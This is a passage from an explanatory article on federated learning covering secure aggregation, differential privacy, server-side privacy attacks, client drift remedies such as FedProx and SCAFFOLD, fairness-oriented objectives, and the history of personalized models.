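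The failure of one attack is also weak evidence that later attacks will fail. Within seven years, researchers went from recovering batches of eight images on an altered network to recovering 128 sentences mixed together from four clients. A system that relies on attacks being difficult therefore has to be retested as attacks improve.

### Secure aggregation

In the secure aggregation protocol that Google's Keith Bonawitz and colleagues designed, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

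Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 5, 3 and 9. They calculate with numbers that go from 0 to 99 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. A and B share the mask 62, A and C share 27, and B and C share 81.

| Client | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +62, +27 | 94 |
| B | 3 | −62, +81 | 22 |
| C | 9 | −27, −81 | 1 |

The three numbers add up to 117, which is 17 on this scale, the correct total. The server can't learn anything about A's update from the 94 alone, because with other masks any update could have produced it. In practice, each mask is a list of random numbers, as long as the update, that the two clients generate from a shared secret.

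Phones often drop out, and then the masks no longer cancel. If C drops out before reporting, A's and B's numbers add up to 16 instead of 8. Clients therefore split their secrets into pieces beforehand and give the pieces to one another. If enough clients remain, they can help the server remove the leftover masks.

With secure aggregation, the server still learns the total of the updates, and so does anyone who can compare successive global models. It would therefore not have stopped Shrikanth and colleagues' attack, which never uses an individual update. Secure aggregation also does not protect training data that the finished model has memorized.

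The protection also depends on who the other clients are. In a Sybil attack, B and C are fake devices that the server controls, so it can subtract their updates from the total to get A's. Kairouz and colleagues warned in 2019 that a server could simulate many such devices, and that clients have no clear way to set up private channels with one another without going through the server. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, point out that adding fake devices is practical, since Google researchers once put 189 of them into Gboard's live training system for a research project. Even if the company as a whole isn't hostile, two or three colluding employees might be enough to approve the necessary code change.

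A server can also isolate one person's gradient without fake devices. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) describes an attack in which the server sends different models to different users. Everyone except the target receives a model whose gradients are zero in the layers of interest, so the total for those layers is the target's gradient.

*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) concludes that secure aggregation is "fundamentally insecure" against a fully malicious server unless a trusted third party is involved. It adds that if clients have to trust the server anyway, federated learning is unnecessary. The second claim goes too far, because trusting a company not to actively attack its users is a smaller demand than trusting it with a permanent archive of their messages.

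### Differential privacy

The limit that differential privacy sets holds whatever attack someone uses. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

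Adding or removing one person can make a result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. If $\delta$ is zero and an observer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that your data was in the training set, seeing the model can make them at most 52 percent sure when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and at most 73 percent sure when it is 1. When $\varepsilon$ is 10, the limit is above 99.99 percent, so the guarantee means very little by itself. The allowance $\delta$ must be much smaller than one divided by the number of people. Otherwise, a procedure that published one random person's entire data could meet the definition.

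The protection also depends on how the two datasets differ. Some guarantees cover only a single example, such as one sentence. They protect a person who typed hundreds of sentences much less than a guarantee covering all of that person's data would.

Training usually meets the definition by clipping and adding noise. Clipping shortens any update $u$ that is longer than a limit $c$:

$$u \leftarrow u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)$$

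If the limit $c$ is 1, an update of length 5 is scaled down to length 1 and keeps its direction. No client can then move the total by more than $c$, and adding random noise in proportion to $c$ hides whether any one client took part. Privacy losses add up over the rounds, so the training as a whole has a privacy budget.

Clipping alone does not protect the data, because it shrinks the weight gradient and the bias gradient of a linear layer by the same factor, so dividing one by the other still gives the input. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 100 of 128 sentences with or without clipping. When they added noise to the average, they recovered none at any noise level they tried.

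Adding noise also makes the model less accurate. Zhu and colleagues found that noise strong enough to stop their attack reduced accuracy on a set of small images from 76.3 to about 45 percent. With a tenth of that noise, accuracy was 73.3 percent, but the images still leaked. They added noise to each gradient before sharing it, which reduces accuracy more than adding noise to the total from many clients. Noise does less harm in large groups because the total grows with the number of clients, while the noise needed to hide one of them does not.

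The amount of noise in the total depends on who adds it. The table assumes 10,000 clients, a clipping limit of 1, and a privacy guarantee that requires noise with a standard deviation (typical size) of 1.

| Who adds the noise | Noise from each client | Noise in the total | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server (central) | None | 1 | The server adds the noise and does not misuse what it saw before |
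| All clients together (distributed) | 0.01 | 1 | Enough other clients are real and add their share |
| Each client for itself (local) | 1 | 100 | The software on the user's own device |

Local noise requires the least trust, but it leaves a hundred times as much noise in the total as central noise does. Distributed noise gives a total as accurate as central noise does, but it needs secure aggregation because each update has almost no protection until it is combined with the others.

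Fake clients defeat this combination. In a 2023 paper by Boenisch and colleagues, the server picks one real user and fills the rest of the round with fake devices that send zeros and add no noise. In the example above, the total is then the target's update with a hundredth of the intended noise. The server also sends trap weights to make the update more revealing. The researchers reconstructed images and text with high fidelity in several such setups. They stress that neither the cryptography nor the mathematics of differential privacy failed. The attack works because the server violates the assumption that most participants are honest.

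They also found that noise protects some examples less well than others. Clipping limits the length of the whole update, so an example whose gradient is concentrated in one neuron can stay under the limit and still stand out clearly from the noise there. They conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise on their own devices.

Some newer methods add noise that is correlated from round to round, which gives better accuracy for the same privacy guarantee. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) warns that a malicious server could repeat a round with different clients to work out the earlier noise and recover past updates. It proposes running the server's part on trusted hardware and having clients audit it.

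With central or distributed noise, the guarantee also covers the finished model, which secure aggregation doesn't protect. But users can't tell from the model on their phone whether the server added the noise, deleted the updates or used real participants in the round. They have to trust the company unless the system can provide proof, for instance from trusted hardware.

### How regulators describe the protection

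Regulators have mostly treated federated learning as a way to reduce risk, but one that still needs checking. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists it in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) among technologies that can help organizations use less personal information and protect what they do use.

The Swedish regulator was more cautious about a pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. It concluded that the model weights each provider shared might contain sensitive information and that the other provider might be able to reconstruct it, although not easily. The project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues regard this as a loss for healthcare and say that the Swedish position has since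 become more favorable. The pilot used tables of patient data, so the image and text studies cannot show how large its risk was.

The most detailed assessment is *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, with Spain's data protection agency. According to the report, organizations that use federated learning share less personal data, and a single breach is very unlikely to expose everything because there is no central store. The report adds that the method does not reduce the amount of personal data that the devices process, and that data protection law still applies to this processing.

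The paper says that reconstructing training data from the updates is complicated and works only for a fraction of the data. This fits most of the evidence, though Shrikanth and colleagues later recovered most of the sentences in some small tests. The paper also says that nobody should assume that updates or finished models are anonymous. Whether they count as personal data needs a technical and legal assessment in each case, which the organization responsible should make when the system is first designed.

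The EDPS recommends secure aggregation, trusted hardware and differential privacy as possible safeguards, alongside ordinary security measures, since no privacy technology "is a silver bullet". It also advises telling people about the risk that someone could reconstruct their data from the updates or the model. The paper is a technical briefing and does not set out the EDPS's official policy.

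## Why can one model fit different users badly?

A global model can serve a client badly for two reasons. Sometimes training doesn't find the best single set of parameters, a problem that better training can fix. At other times it does find them, but they are still wrong for some clients. That problem would remain even if a company pooled all the data and trained on it perfectly.

### Client drift

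In the earlier two-client example, averaging led to the best shared value only because the two loss curves had the same shape. Suppose instead that client A has a weight of 0.75 and client B a weight of 0.25, and that their losses are

$$F_A(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-2)^2, \qquad F_B(w) = 2(w-10)^2$$

Their best values are still 2 and 10, but B's curve now bends four times as sharply, so the same error costs B four times as much. The gradients are $w-2$ for A and $4(w-10)$ for B. At the best shared value, the weighted gradients cancel:

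$$0.75(w-2) + 0.25 \cdot 4(w-10) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{11.5}{1.75} \approx 6.57$$

If each client trains until it reaches its own minimum, A sends 2 and B sends 10. The server averages them to $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 10 = 4$. More rounds don't help, because the clients start from 4 and return to 2 and 10. The weighted loss is 19.5 at 4 but only 13.7 at 6.57. Averaging the parameters ignores how much each client's loss increases away from its own minimum.

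Taking fewer or smaller local steps reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, repeated rounds settle at 6.57 if each client takes one step per round, 5.43 with five, 4.70 with ten and 4.20 with twenty. Ten steps of size 0.01 settle at 6.31, but each round closes only 16 percent of the remaining distance, compared with 74 percent for ten steps of size 0.1. Both remedies require more communication, which local training was meant to reduce.

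Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) gave this explanation of client drift in *SCAFFOLD* and proved that drift can make FedAvg slower than FedSGD, which takes one step per round. Their proof covers the case where every client takes part in every round and calculates exact gradients, so drift can occur even without random sampling of clients or examples.

### How much accuracy drift can cost

In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy falls when clients hold different kinds of data. They used three tasks with ten classes each: handwritten digits, small color photographs and spoken keywords. They divided each training set equally among ten clients, first at random, then with two classes per client, and finally with only one. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the pooled data.

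With randomly divided data, FedAvg was almost as accurate as pooled training. With two classes per client and small batches, its accuracy was lower than pooled training's by about 2 percentage points on digits, 16 on photographs and 15 on keywords. With one class per client, the gaps were 11, 51 and 55 points. The pooled networks had the same design and the same data, so a good single model existed, but FedAvg did not find it. Zhao and colleagues also started FedAvg from a photograph classifier already trained on pooled data, and its accuracy fell. Similarly, if FedAvg started at the right answer of 6.57 in the example above, it would still move to 4.

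These are extreme divisions, since few real users have examples of only one class. Zhao and colleagues therefore also varied the imbalance gradually. For each client, they added up the differences between its share of each class and that class's share of the whole dataset:

$$\text{distance}_k = \sum_{y} \left| p_k(y) - p(y) \right|$$

With ten equally common classes, the distance is 0 for a client whose mix of classes matches the overall mix, 1.6 for a client with equal amounts of two classes and 1.8 for a client with only one class. Accuracy on the photographs was 81 percent at a distance of 0, 78 percent at 1.08 and 74 percent at 1.44. It then fell steeply, to 54 percent at 1.76 and 44 percent at 1.8. Moderate differences between clients' data therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in this test. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) also found that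 federated training came close to pooled accuracy when clients had similar mixes of classes.

Accuracy falls steeply when each client's data has almost no variety, so adding a little variety helps a lot. Zhao and colleagues gave every client some examples from a common set containing all classes. A set equal to 5 percent of the data raised accuracy on the photographs by about 30 points. But someone has to collect that set centrally and send it to every device, which is hard to do for private messages.

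### Correcting drift while keeping one model

Two well-known methods change the local training instead. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed FedProx, which adds a penalty for moving away from the parameters $w^t$ that the server sent at the start of the round:

$$\min_w \; F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w^t \rVert^2$$

The larger $\mu$ is, the closer each client stays to the shared starting point. If both clients in the drift example solve this problem exactly in every round, they settle at 4.78 when $\mu$ is 1 and at 6.09 when it is 10. Both results are closer to 6.57 than 4 is, but neither reaches it. The stronger penalty slows training, since each round closes 14 percent of the remaining distance instead of 58 percent.

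FedAvg systems commonly discard the work of devices that run out of time. FedProx's second change is to use whatever those devices have finished. This matters for fairness as well as speed, because slow phones may belong to people whose data differs from everyone else's. In very uneven settings, FedProx improved test accuracy over FedAvg by an average of 22 percentage points. That figure combines both changes, so it doesn't measure the effect of the penalty alone.

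SCAFFOLD, the method that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, estimates the drift and subtracts it. Each client keeps an estimate $c_k$ of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average $c$ of all these estimates. A local step then becomes

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k - h\left(\nabla F_k(w_k) - c_k + c\right)$$

At 6.57, A's gradient is 4.57 and B's is −13.71. Weighted by 0.75 and 0.25, they cancel, so $c$ is 0. Under FedAvg, A would still follow its own gradient toward 2. Under SCAFFOLD, each client subtracts its own gradient estimate (4.57 for A, −13.71 for B), so both can take many local steps without leaving the shared optimum. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) likewise describes the ideal correction as one that cancels each client's gradient at the shared optimum, so that all clients converge to the same point.

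Karimireddy and colleagues compared the methods by training a logistic regression on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They used 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. The table shows how many rounds each method needed to reach 50 percent accuracy. For the middle column, each client received a tenth of its data at random and the rest sorted by class.

| Method | Local passes per round | Sorted by class | One tenth random | Fully random |
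|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD | One step | 317 | 365 | 416 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 258 | 74 | 83 |
| | 5 | 428 | 34 | 10 |
| | 20 | Over 1,000 | 18 | 4 |
| SCAFFOLD | 1 | 77 | 62 | 60 |
| | 5 | 152 | 20 | 10 |
| | 20 | 266 | 11 | 4 |
| FedProx | 1 | Over 1,000 | 979 | 459 |
| | 20 | Over 1,000 | 916 | 351 |

SCAFFOLD was the only method that was faster than FedSGD on fully sorted data no matter how long the clients trained. FedProx did badly, but the researchers fixed $\mu$ at 1 and acknowledged that tuning it could help, so this is not a fair test of the method. The middle column is perhaps the most useful in practice. When a tenth of the data was distributed at random, 20 local passes made FedAvg about 20 times faster than FedSGD, but on fully sorted data the same 20 passes made it more than three times slower.

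SCAFFOLD's advantage was smaller with a neural network. After 1,000 rounds on sorted data, it reached 80.1 percent accuracy and FedAvg reached 78.7 percent. SCAFFOLD also requires clients to send and receive a second set of numbers as large as the model's parameters, and to store their estimates between rounds. It therefore suits cross-silo projects better than phones, which rarely take part often enough to build up a useful estimate.

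Later theory has strengthened the case for local training. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, proves that local steps can reduce the number of communication rounds in ProxSkip and its federated version, Scaffnew. A further result covers rounds in which only some clients take part. But all these methods look for the same shared optimum. In the drift example, they bring the clients to 6.57, even though the best value for client A is 2.

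### When the best single model is still wrong

The earlier two-client example, with squared errors and means of 2 and 10, has no drift, but it shows the second failure. Suppose all of A's numbers are 2 and all of B's are 10. At the shared optimum of 4, A's loss is $(4-2)^2 = 4$ and B's is $(4-10)^2 = 36$. Each client could have a loss of 0 with its own parameter, but no training method can achieve this for both clients with one shared parameter.

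Whether a neural network faces the same problem depends on how the clients' data differs. The probability that client $k$ has an input $x$ with the correct answer $y$ is the product of two parts:

$$P_k(x, y) = P_k(x)\,P_k(y \mid x)$$

Clients can differ in which inputs they have or in which answers are right for a given input. If only the inputs differ, a model that learns the right answers for all inputs is the best model for every client. If the right answers differ, a shared model can't give every client the right answer to the same input. The survey by Kairouz and colleagues divides non-IID data into five kinds.

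| What differs between clients | Example | Can one flexible model serve everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | People write the same digit with a different slant | Yes |
| How common each answer is | One client has mostly threes, another mostly eights | Yes, if the input makes the answer clear |
| What the same answer looks like | Houses look different from country to country | Yes, if it learns all the versions |
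| The right answer to the same input | Two people continue "see you" differently | Only if the input also reveals who is asking |
| The amount of data | One user types far more than another | Yes, but training may favor the heavy user |

Zhao and colleagues' experiments belong in the second row. A picture of a ship has the same label on every client, so one network could learn all ten classes, and the problem was in the training. The second row's condition is necessary, though, because some inputs are ambiguous. If a smudged digit could be a three or an eight, the better guess depends on which digit the client usually writes, and the case becomes one of different answers to the same input.

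A proof in *Agnostic Federated Learning* shows the drawback of the fourth row. It uses two clients with equal amounts of data and only one possible input, such as the words "see you". The first user always types "tomorrow" next, while the second types "tomorrow" half the time and "later" the other half. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word the user typed.

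In the pooled data, "tomorrow" is right three quarters of the time, so the best shared model gives it a probability of 75 percent. The first user's average loss is then 0.29 and the second user's is 0.84. If each user had a separate prediction, the losses would be 0 and 0.69. The second user's loss can't go below 0.69 because that user's choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss. More data or a larger network would not improve the shared model, because it receives the same input for both users.

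Telling the model who is asking would solve the problem. *Agnostic Federated Learning* notes that a model can take the client's group as an input if the group is known when the model is used. One set of parameters could then give "tomorrow" a probability of 100 percent for the first user and 50 percent for the second. Because the users receive different predictions, whether this is still one model for everyone depends partly on how "one model" is defined. This approach also requires enough data to learn what each user or group prefers.

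### A test with sensor data

If a federated model does badly on some clients, comparing it with a model trained on pooled data can show whether those clients need a model of their own. Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, for software that looks for unusual activity in connected devices. Of their ten clients, eight held data from ordinary and industrial devices, and two held records and alerts from patient monitors. About 95 percent of the medical test records were anomalies, compared with 47 percent of the others.

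Two logistic regression models of the same kind, one trained on the pooled data and the other with FedAvg, flagged every record they gave at least a 50 percent chance of being an anomaly. The pooled model caught 99.3 percent of the anomalies (a recall of 0.993), while the federated model caught 53.0 percent (0.530). Almost all the loss in recall was on the medical clients, where it fell from 0.995 to 0.290. On the other devices, it fell from 0.992 to 0.917.

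Having a single model was not by itself the cause, because the pooled model also had only one set of parameters. The federated run is further evidence of this. Overall recall was at least 0.991 in each of the first four rounds, then began to swing, dropping to 0.373 in round 19 and ending at 0.530 in round 20. Early training had produced a shared model that caught nearly all the anomalies, and the researchers would have seen little failure if they had stopped after round four.

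Robalino-Díaz and colleagues blame the model's probabilities more than its ability to tell anomalies from normal records. Both models ranked anomalies above normal records almost perfectly overall, scoring 0.995 out of 1. But the federated model gave most medical anomalies a probability below 50 percent, so it didn't flag them. Recalibration, which rescales the probabilities without retraining the model, raised overall recall to 0.999 and medical recall to 0.990.

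This repair is less impressive for the medical clients than it sounds. Anomalies make up 95 percent of their records, and a detector that flags every record has perfect recall. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on anomalies and on normal records, fell from 0.645 to 0.607 after recalibration. This implies that the recalibrated model wrongly flagged about 78 percent of the normal medical records. The medical clients' ranking score of 0.940 was also lower than the overall score, so the overall score hides some weakness on their data.

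Another reason for caution is that the inputs included the proportion of anomalous events in each record, which nearly gives the model the answer. The paper's tables also disagree about how much data some clients had, so it isn't clear how much weight each one carried. By either count, though, the medical clients held a large share of the data, so they were not a small minority outweighed by the other clients. The study is weak evidence about how well such detectors work in hospitals, but good evidence that a poor federated result doesn't prove the need for separate models.

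### Changing whose loss counts

When clients really do need different answers, a single model can still distribute the loss differently. *Agnostic Federated Learning*, by Mohri, Sivek and Suresh at Google, replaces the fixed weights $n_k/n$ with the least favorable ones:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; \sum_{k} \lambda_k F_k(w)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a list of weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is the set of lists that the designer considers possible. If any weights are possible, the maximum puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, so training minimizes the worst client's loss. The aim is a model that works well for any mix of users. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) still starts from the problem that the true mix is unknown and may differ from the clients' shares of the data.

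Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, considered this too rigid and proposed a range of compromises, q-fair federated learning:

$$\min_w \; \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

The weights $p_k$ are usually the clients' shares of the data. In the gradient of this objective, each client's usual contribution is multiplied by $F_k(w)^q$, so clients with high losses count for more. With $q = 0$, nothing changes. With $q = 1$, a client whose loss is nine times as high gets nine times the extra weight. As $q$ grows, the objective approaches the agnostic one. The two clients with values of 2 and 10 show the effect:

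| Objective | Shared value | A's loss | B's loss | Average over all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ($q=0$) | 4 | 4 | 36 | 12 |
| q-fair, $q=1$ | 5.28 | 10.7 | 22.3 | 13.6 |
| q-fair, $q=5$ | 5.80 | 14.4 | 17.6 | 15.2 |
| Agnostic | 6 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Client B gains at client A's expense, and the average loss gets worse. Both clients still have losses well above 0, which each could reach with its own value.

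Experiments on real data show similar trade-offs. Mohri and colleagues used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, treating people with and without doctorates as two groups. Agnostic training raised accuracy for people with doctorates from 69.6 to 71.5 percent but lowered overall accuracy from 82.1 to 80.1 percent. Only 413 of the 32,561 training records, about 1 percent, belonged to people with doctorates, so a small group gained about two points while accuracy for the rest fell by about as much. That may be worthwhile if the model must work well for the small group, but it is hard to justify as a general rule.

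Li and colleagues got better results with q-fair training, which reduced the variance of accuracy across devices by an average of 45 percent while keeping average accuracy about the same. In a task that identified vehicles from sensor readings, accuracy on the worst tenth of devices rose from 43.0 to 69.9 percent. The best tenth lost less than two points, and average accuracy rose slightly, from 87.3 to 87.7 percent. This suggests that the worst devices had low accuracy more because ordinary training gave them too little weight than because they needed a different model from the others. In such cases, reweighting improves accuracy on the worst devices with little loss of accuracy on the others.

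It did less for a model that classified tweets by mood, raising accuracy on the worst-served tenth of accounts from 15.9 to 23.0 percent. Guessing between the two possible answers would average 50 percent. Some of these accounts probably had so few test tweets that chance explains part of the low score, but the model was still of little use to them.

Concentrating on the highest loss has another weakness, because a client's loss can be high simply because its data is hard to predict. In the "see you" example, the agnostic solution gives "tomorrow" a probability of 50 percent. This lowers the unpredictable user's loss from 0.84 to 0.69 but raises the predictable user's from 0.29 to 0.69. The increase is almost three times the reduction, and no model could remove the unpredictable user's remaining loss.

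The worst client is also hard to identify when clients are phones. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the method's statistical guarantee depends on the client with the fewest examples, and a phone typically has only a few hundred. It therefore pools phones into larger groups. Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping them by the user's native language or by the app in use. Pooling makes the estimates more reliable, but protecting the worst group does not protect a person whose needs differ from the rest of that group.

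A language experiment by Mohri and colleagues shows most directly that, even with reweighting, a shared model can still fit each kind of data worse than a separate model would. They combined film dialogue with written documents and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Ordinary training on both gave 97 on documents and 62.5 on dialogue. Agnostic training improved documents to 86 but worsened dialogue to 78.5. Two separate models, each trained on one kind of text, scored 84 on documents and 61 on dialogue.

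## When and why did researchers begin to question the single model?

The Google researchers who founded federated learning published evidence against the single model themselves in October 2016, six months before they announced federated learning to the public. All of them later worked on alternatives.

### What the founders measured in 2016

The evidence comes from the experiment on social network posts, where the task was to predict whether a post would get at least one comment. Konečný and colleagues reported how often three ways of predicting were wrong on each author's later posts:

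| Method of prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Always answer "no comment" | 33.16% |
| The best shared model, using the words in the post | 26.27% |
| Whatever happened to most of the author's earlier posts | 17.14% |

The shared model avoided about a fifth of the errors that the first method made, while predicting from the comment author's own record avoided almost half. Using that record doesn't require federated learning, since a phone can count its owner's comments by itself. The researchers wrote that knowing the author was "more useful than knowing what they said", and added that this was perhaps not surprising.

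Some authors probably have more readers than others, so the same words can attract comments for one author and none for another. The shared model's only input was the words, and it might have done as well as the third method if it had also been given each author's past comment rate. The figures therefore show that a good prediction depends on the author, but they don't show that every author needs separate parameters. These authors had also written many posts, so their records were more reliable than a new user's would be.

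Konečný and colleagues concluded that adapting the global model to each user could improve it further. They described this personalization as common in industry but separate from the optimization problem they were solving, and called it "a natural next step, but beyond the scope of this work". They also suggested using it to measure how much the data differ between devices. If every device held a random sample of the data, adapting a model to one device would only fit noise, so a large gain from adapting shows that the data differ. At the end of the paper, they proposed training a personalized model together with the global one.

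The public announcement in 2017 also combined a shared model with personalization. McMahan and Ramage suggested that phones use their improved copies at once, included a diagram of a phone that "personalizes the model locally", and noted that what people type can have "a style all its own". The founders knew that users differ, but they postponed dealing with those differences while they worked out how to train one model.

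### Separate but related models

Smith, Chiang and colleagues (2017), in *Federated Multi-Task Learning*, made separate models the goal. They wrote that earlier federated methods had all aimed at a single global model, and that this limited how well they could handle non-IID data. Their alternative came from multi-task learning, an established field that trains models for several related tasks together so that each can benefit from the others' data. Smith and colleagues treated each client as a task:

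$$\min_{W,\,\Omega}\; \sum_{k}\sum_{i \in P_k} f_i(w_k) + \mathcal{R}(W,\Omega)$$

Here $w_k$ stands for client $k$'s parameters, $W$ for all the clients' parameters together, and $\Omega$ for a table of how the clients are related. The first term is the usual loss, except that it is computed for each client's own model on that client's examples. The second term, $\mathcal{R}$, penalizes models that don't fit the relationships in the table, for example by pulling the models of similar clients together. The algorithm, MOCHA, alternates between two steps: the clients improve their models while the table stays fixed, and then the server updates the table using only the models, not the clients' data.

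The researchers compared three approaches on three sets of sensor data. The first came from phones carried by 30 people, and the task was to tell sitting from other activities. The second came from 38 people wearing Google Glass, a computer built into a pair of glasses, and the task was to tell when they were eating. The third came from 23 roadside sensors, and the task was to distinguish two types of vehicle.

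| Average error | Phones | Glasses | Roadside sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global model | 2.23% | 5.34% | 13.4% |
| A separate model for each client, trained alone | 1.34% | 4.92% | 7.81% |
| Separate but related models | 0.46% | 2.02% | 6.59% |

The global model did worst on all three datasets. Client drift can't be the reason, because the researchers trained the global model on the pooled data. However, all the models were linear classifiers, and a single neural network might have handled more of the differences between clients.

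Each client also had at least 210 examples, which was plenty for such simple models. When the researchers reduced some clients to a handful of examples, on the phone data the models trained alone became worse than the global model, with an error of 3.87 percent against 2.41 percent. The related models still did best, at 1.93 percent. On the other two datasets, the global model remained the worst.

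MOCHA could not have replaced the system behind Google's keyboard. It did not apply to neural networks, and Avent and colleagues point out that most multi-task methods need every client to take part in every round and keep its own model between rounds. These requirements are realistic for a few hospitals but not for millions of phones.

Smith and colleagues were in contact with the founders, not opposed to them. They thanked McMahan and Konečný for discussions and feedback, and MOCHA extends CoCoA, a method that Smith and Konečný had both helped to develop. Konečný's doctoral thesis, *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017), lists Smith, McMahan and Ramage among his collaborators. Smith and her co-author Sanjabi also continued to work on the single model. Two years later they helped to develop q-fair federated learning, which keeps one model but changes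 how much each device's loss counts in training.

### A daytime model and a nighttime model

A scheduling problem led Google's own researchers to the idea of using separate models. Phones train mostly at night, so the server receives updates from users in different parts of the world at different hours. *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Eichner, Koren and colleagues, 2019) examines how this affects training. Four of its five authors, including McMahan, worked at Google.

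Eichner and colleagues noted that recent Gboard models had trained for about 1.2 million steps over four or five days. The server therefore took many steps with each group of phones but returned to each group only four or five times. They proved that this pattern can leave a single model with a much larger error. In the worst case, the error shrinks only in proportion to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of days, no matter how many steps each day contains. With randomly mixed data, it would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the total number of steps. For four days and 1.2 million steps, the first bound is about 270 times the second, ignoring constants. The proof uses an especially difficult problem and covers simpler models than Gboard's neural network, so this ratio doesn't estimate the harm to Gboard.

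Researchers asked, "Why should we insist on a single consensus predictor?" In their "pluralistic" solution, the server runs training as usual but averages the parameters from the daytime steps to make a daytime model and those from the nighttime steps to make a nighttime model.

Suppose the phones available by day hold numbers with a mean of 2, those available by night hold numbers with a mean of 10, and the model again predicts every number with one parameter. If each day and each night consists of 20 training steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter eventually swings between 2.1 and 9.9. It averages about 3.6 over the daytime steps and 8.4 over the nighttime steps. Each average is much closer to its group's mean than 6, the best shared value, is.

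In April 2019, Eichner, McMahan and their colleagues dropped the requirement of one model but still used it as the standard of success. They proved that their models do as well on average as the best single model would have done with randomly mixed data. Multi-task learning tries to beat that single model by making assumptions about how the tasks are related. They preferred to avoid such assumptions and were "resorting to pluralism only in order to overcome data heterogeneity".

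### The 2019 workshop and its survey

Google hosted a workshop on federated learning at its Seattle office on June 17 and 18, 2019. McMahan and Peter Kairouz of Google coordinated and edited the long survey by Avent and colleagues that grew out of this meeting. In the revised text of March 2021, the authors describe training one global model on everyone's data as "the original goal of federated learning" and ask whether it is "even the right goal".

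Avent and colleagues acknowledge that a single model suits new users and can be checked before release. But a phone that helps to train a global model must already be able to train on its own data, so it could keep its own model instead. They write that local models can turn non-IID data "from a bug to a feature". For example, if each client's examples all have the same label, a good global model may be very hard to find, while a local model only has to predict that label every time.

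The survey also discusses a 2019 experiment that found a gap in accuracy between global and personalized models. Avent and colleagues considered this a good argument for making personalization central to federated learning. The same experiment suggested that training for the best global accuracy might make a model harder to personalize. Avent and colleagues did not reject the global model, though, and they left open when a client can expect a shared model to be better than its own.

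### Users who did better alone

In February 2020, researchers at Cornell University tested whether the shared model benefits individual users. One of them, Vitaly Shmatikov, had proposed a forerunner of federated learning with Reza Shokri in 2015. Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) argued in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* that rational users will take part only if the shared model is more accurate for them than one they could train alone. Earlier studies had mostly reported accuracy for all users together, which doesn't show whether each user gets a better model by taking part.

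Researchers took a month of posts by 80,000 Reddit users, each with between 150 and 500 posts, and trained a shared network to predict the next word. They then trained a separate network from scratch for each user and compared it with the shared one on the last tenth of that user's posts. They repeated the comparison with differential privacy, and again with the median of the clients' updates in place of the average, which limits the influence of malicious clients.

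| How the server combined updates | Users whose own model was better | The same after adapting the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 7,377 (9.2%) | 28 (0.04%) |
| Average with differential privacy | 16,931 (21.2%) | 1,465 (1.9%) |
| Median | 41,720 (52.2%) | 14,809 (18.7%) |

The protections made the shared model worse for many users because they limit how much any unusual participant's updates can change it, and it can learn to serve such participants only from those updates. Adapting the model to each user, mainly by training it a little further on that user's own text, removed most of the problem. Yu and colleagues tested the adapted models on 79,097 of the users.

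An appendix to the paper suggests that the shared model served the 7,377 users about as well as it served users overall. Its average accuracy was 20.3 percent for them and 20.0 percent for all users. They stood out because their own models did unusually well. Yu and colleagues found that such users wrote few and simple words in sentences unlike other people's, and they give the example of someone repeating "gucci gang". A small model can easily learn a habit like that.

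The comparison also favored local training, since every user had at least 150 posts. Each user's test set contained only 15 to 50 posts, so chance must have decided some cases in both directions. In a second test, with photographs divided among 100 clients, only one client did better with its own model than with the one produced by ordinary averaging. The finding that holds up best is that a particular user can't judge from overall accuracy whether sharing helps them. *Can Fair Federated Learning reduce the need for Personalisation?* (2023) later used the same measure, counting the clients for whom a federated model was more accurate than their own.

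### Why a participant might stay or leave

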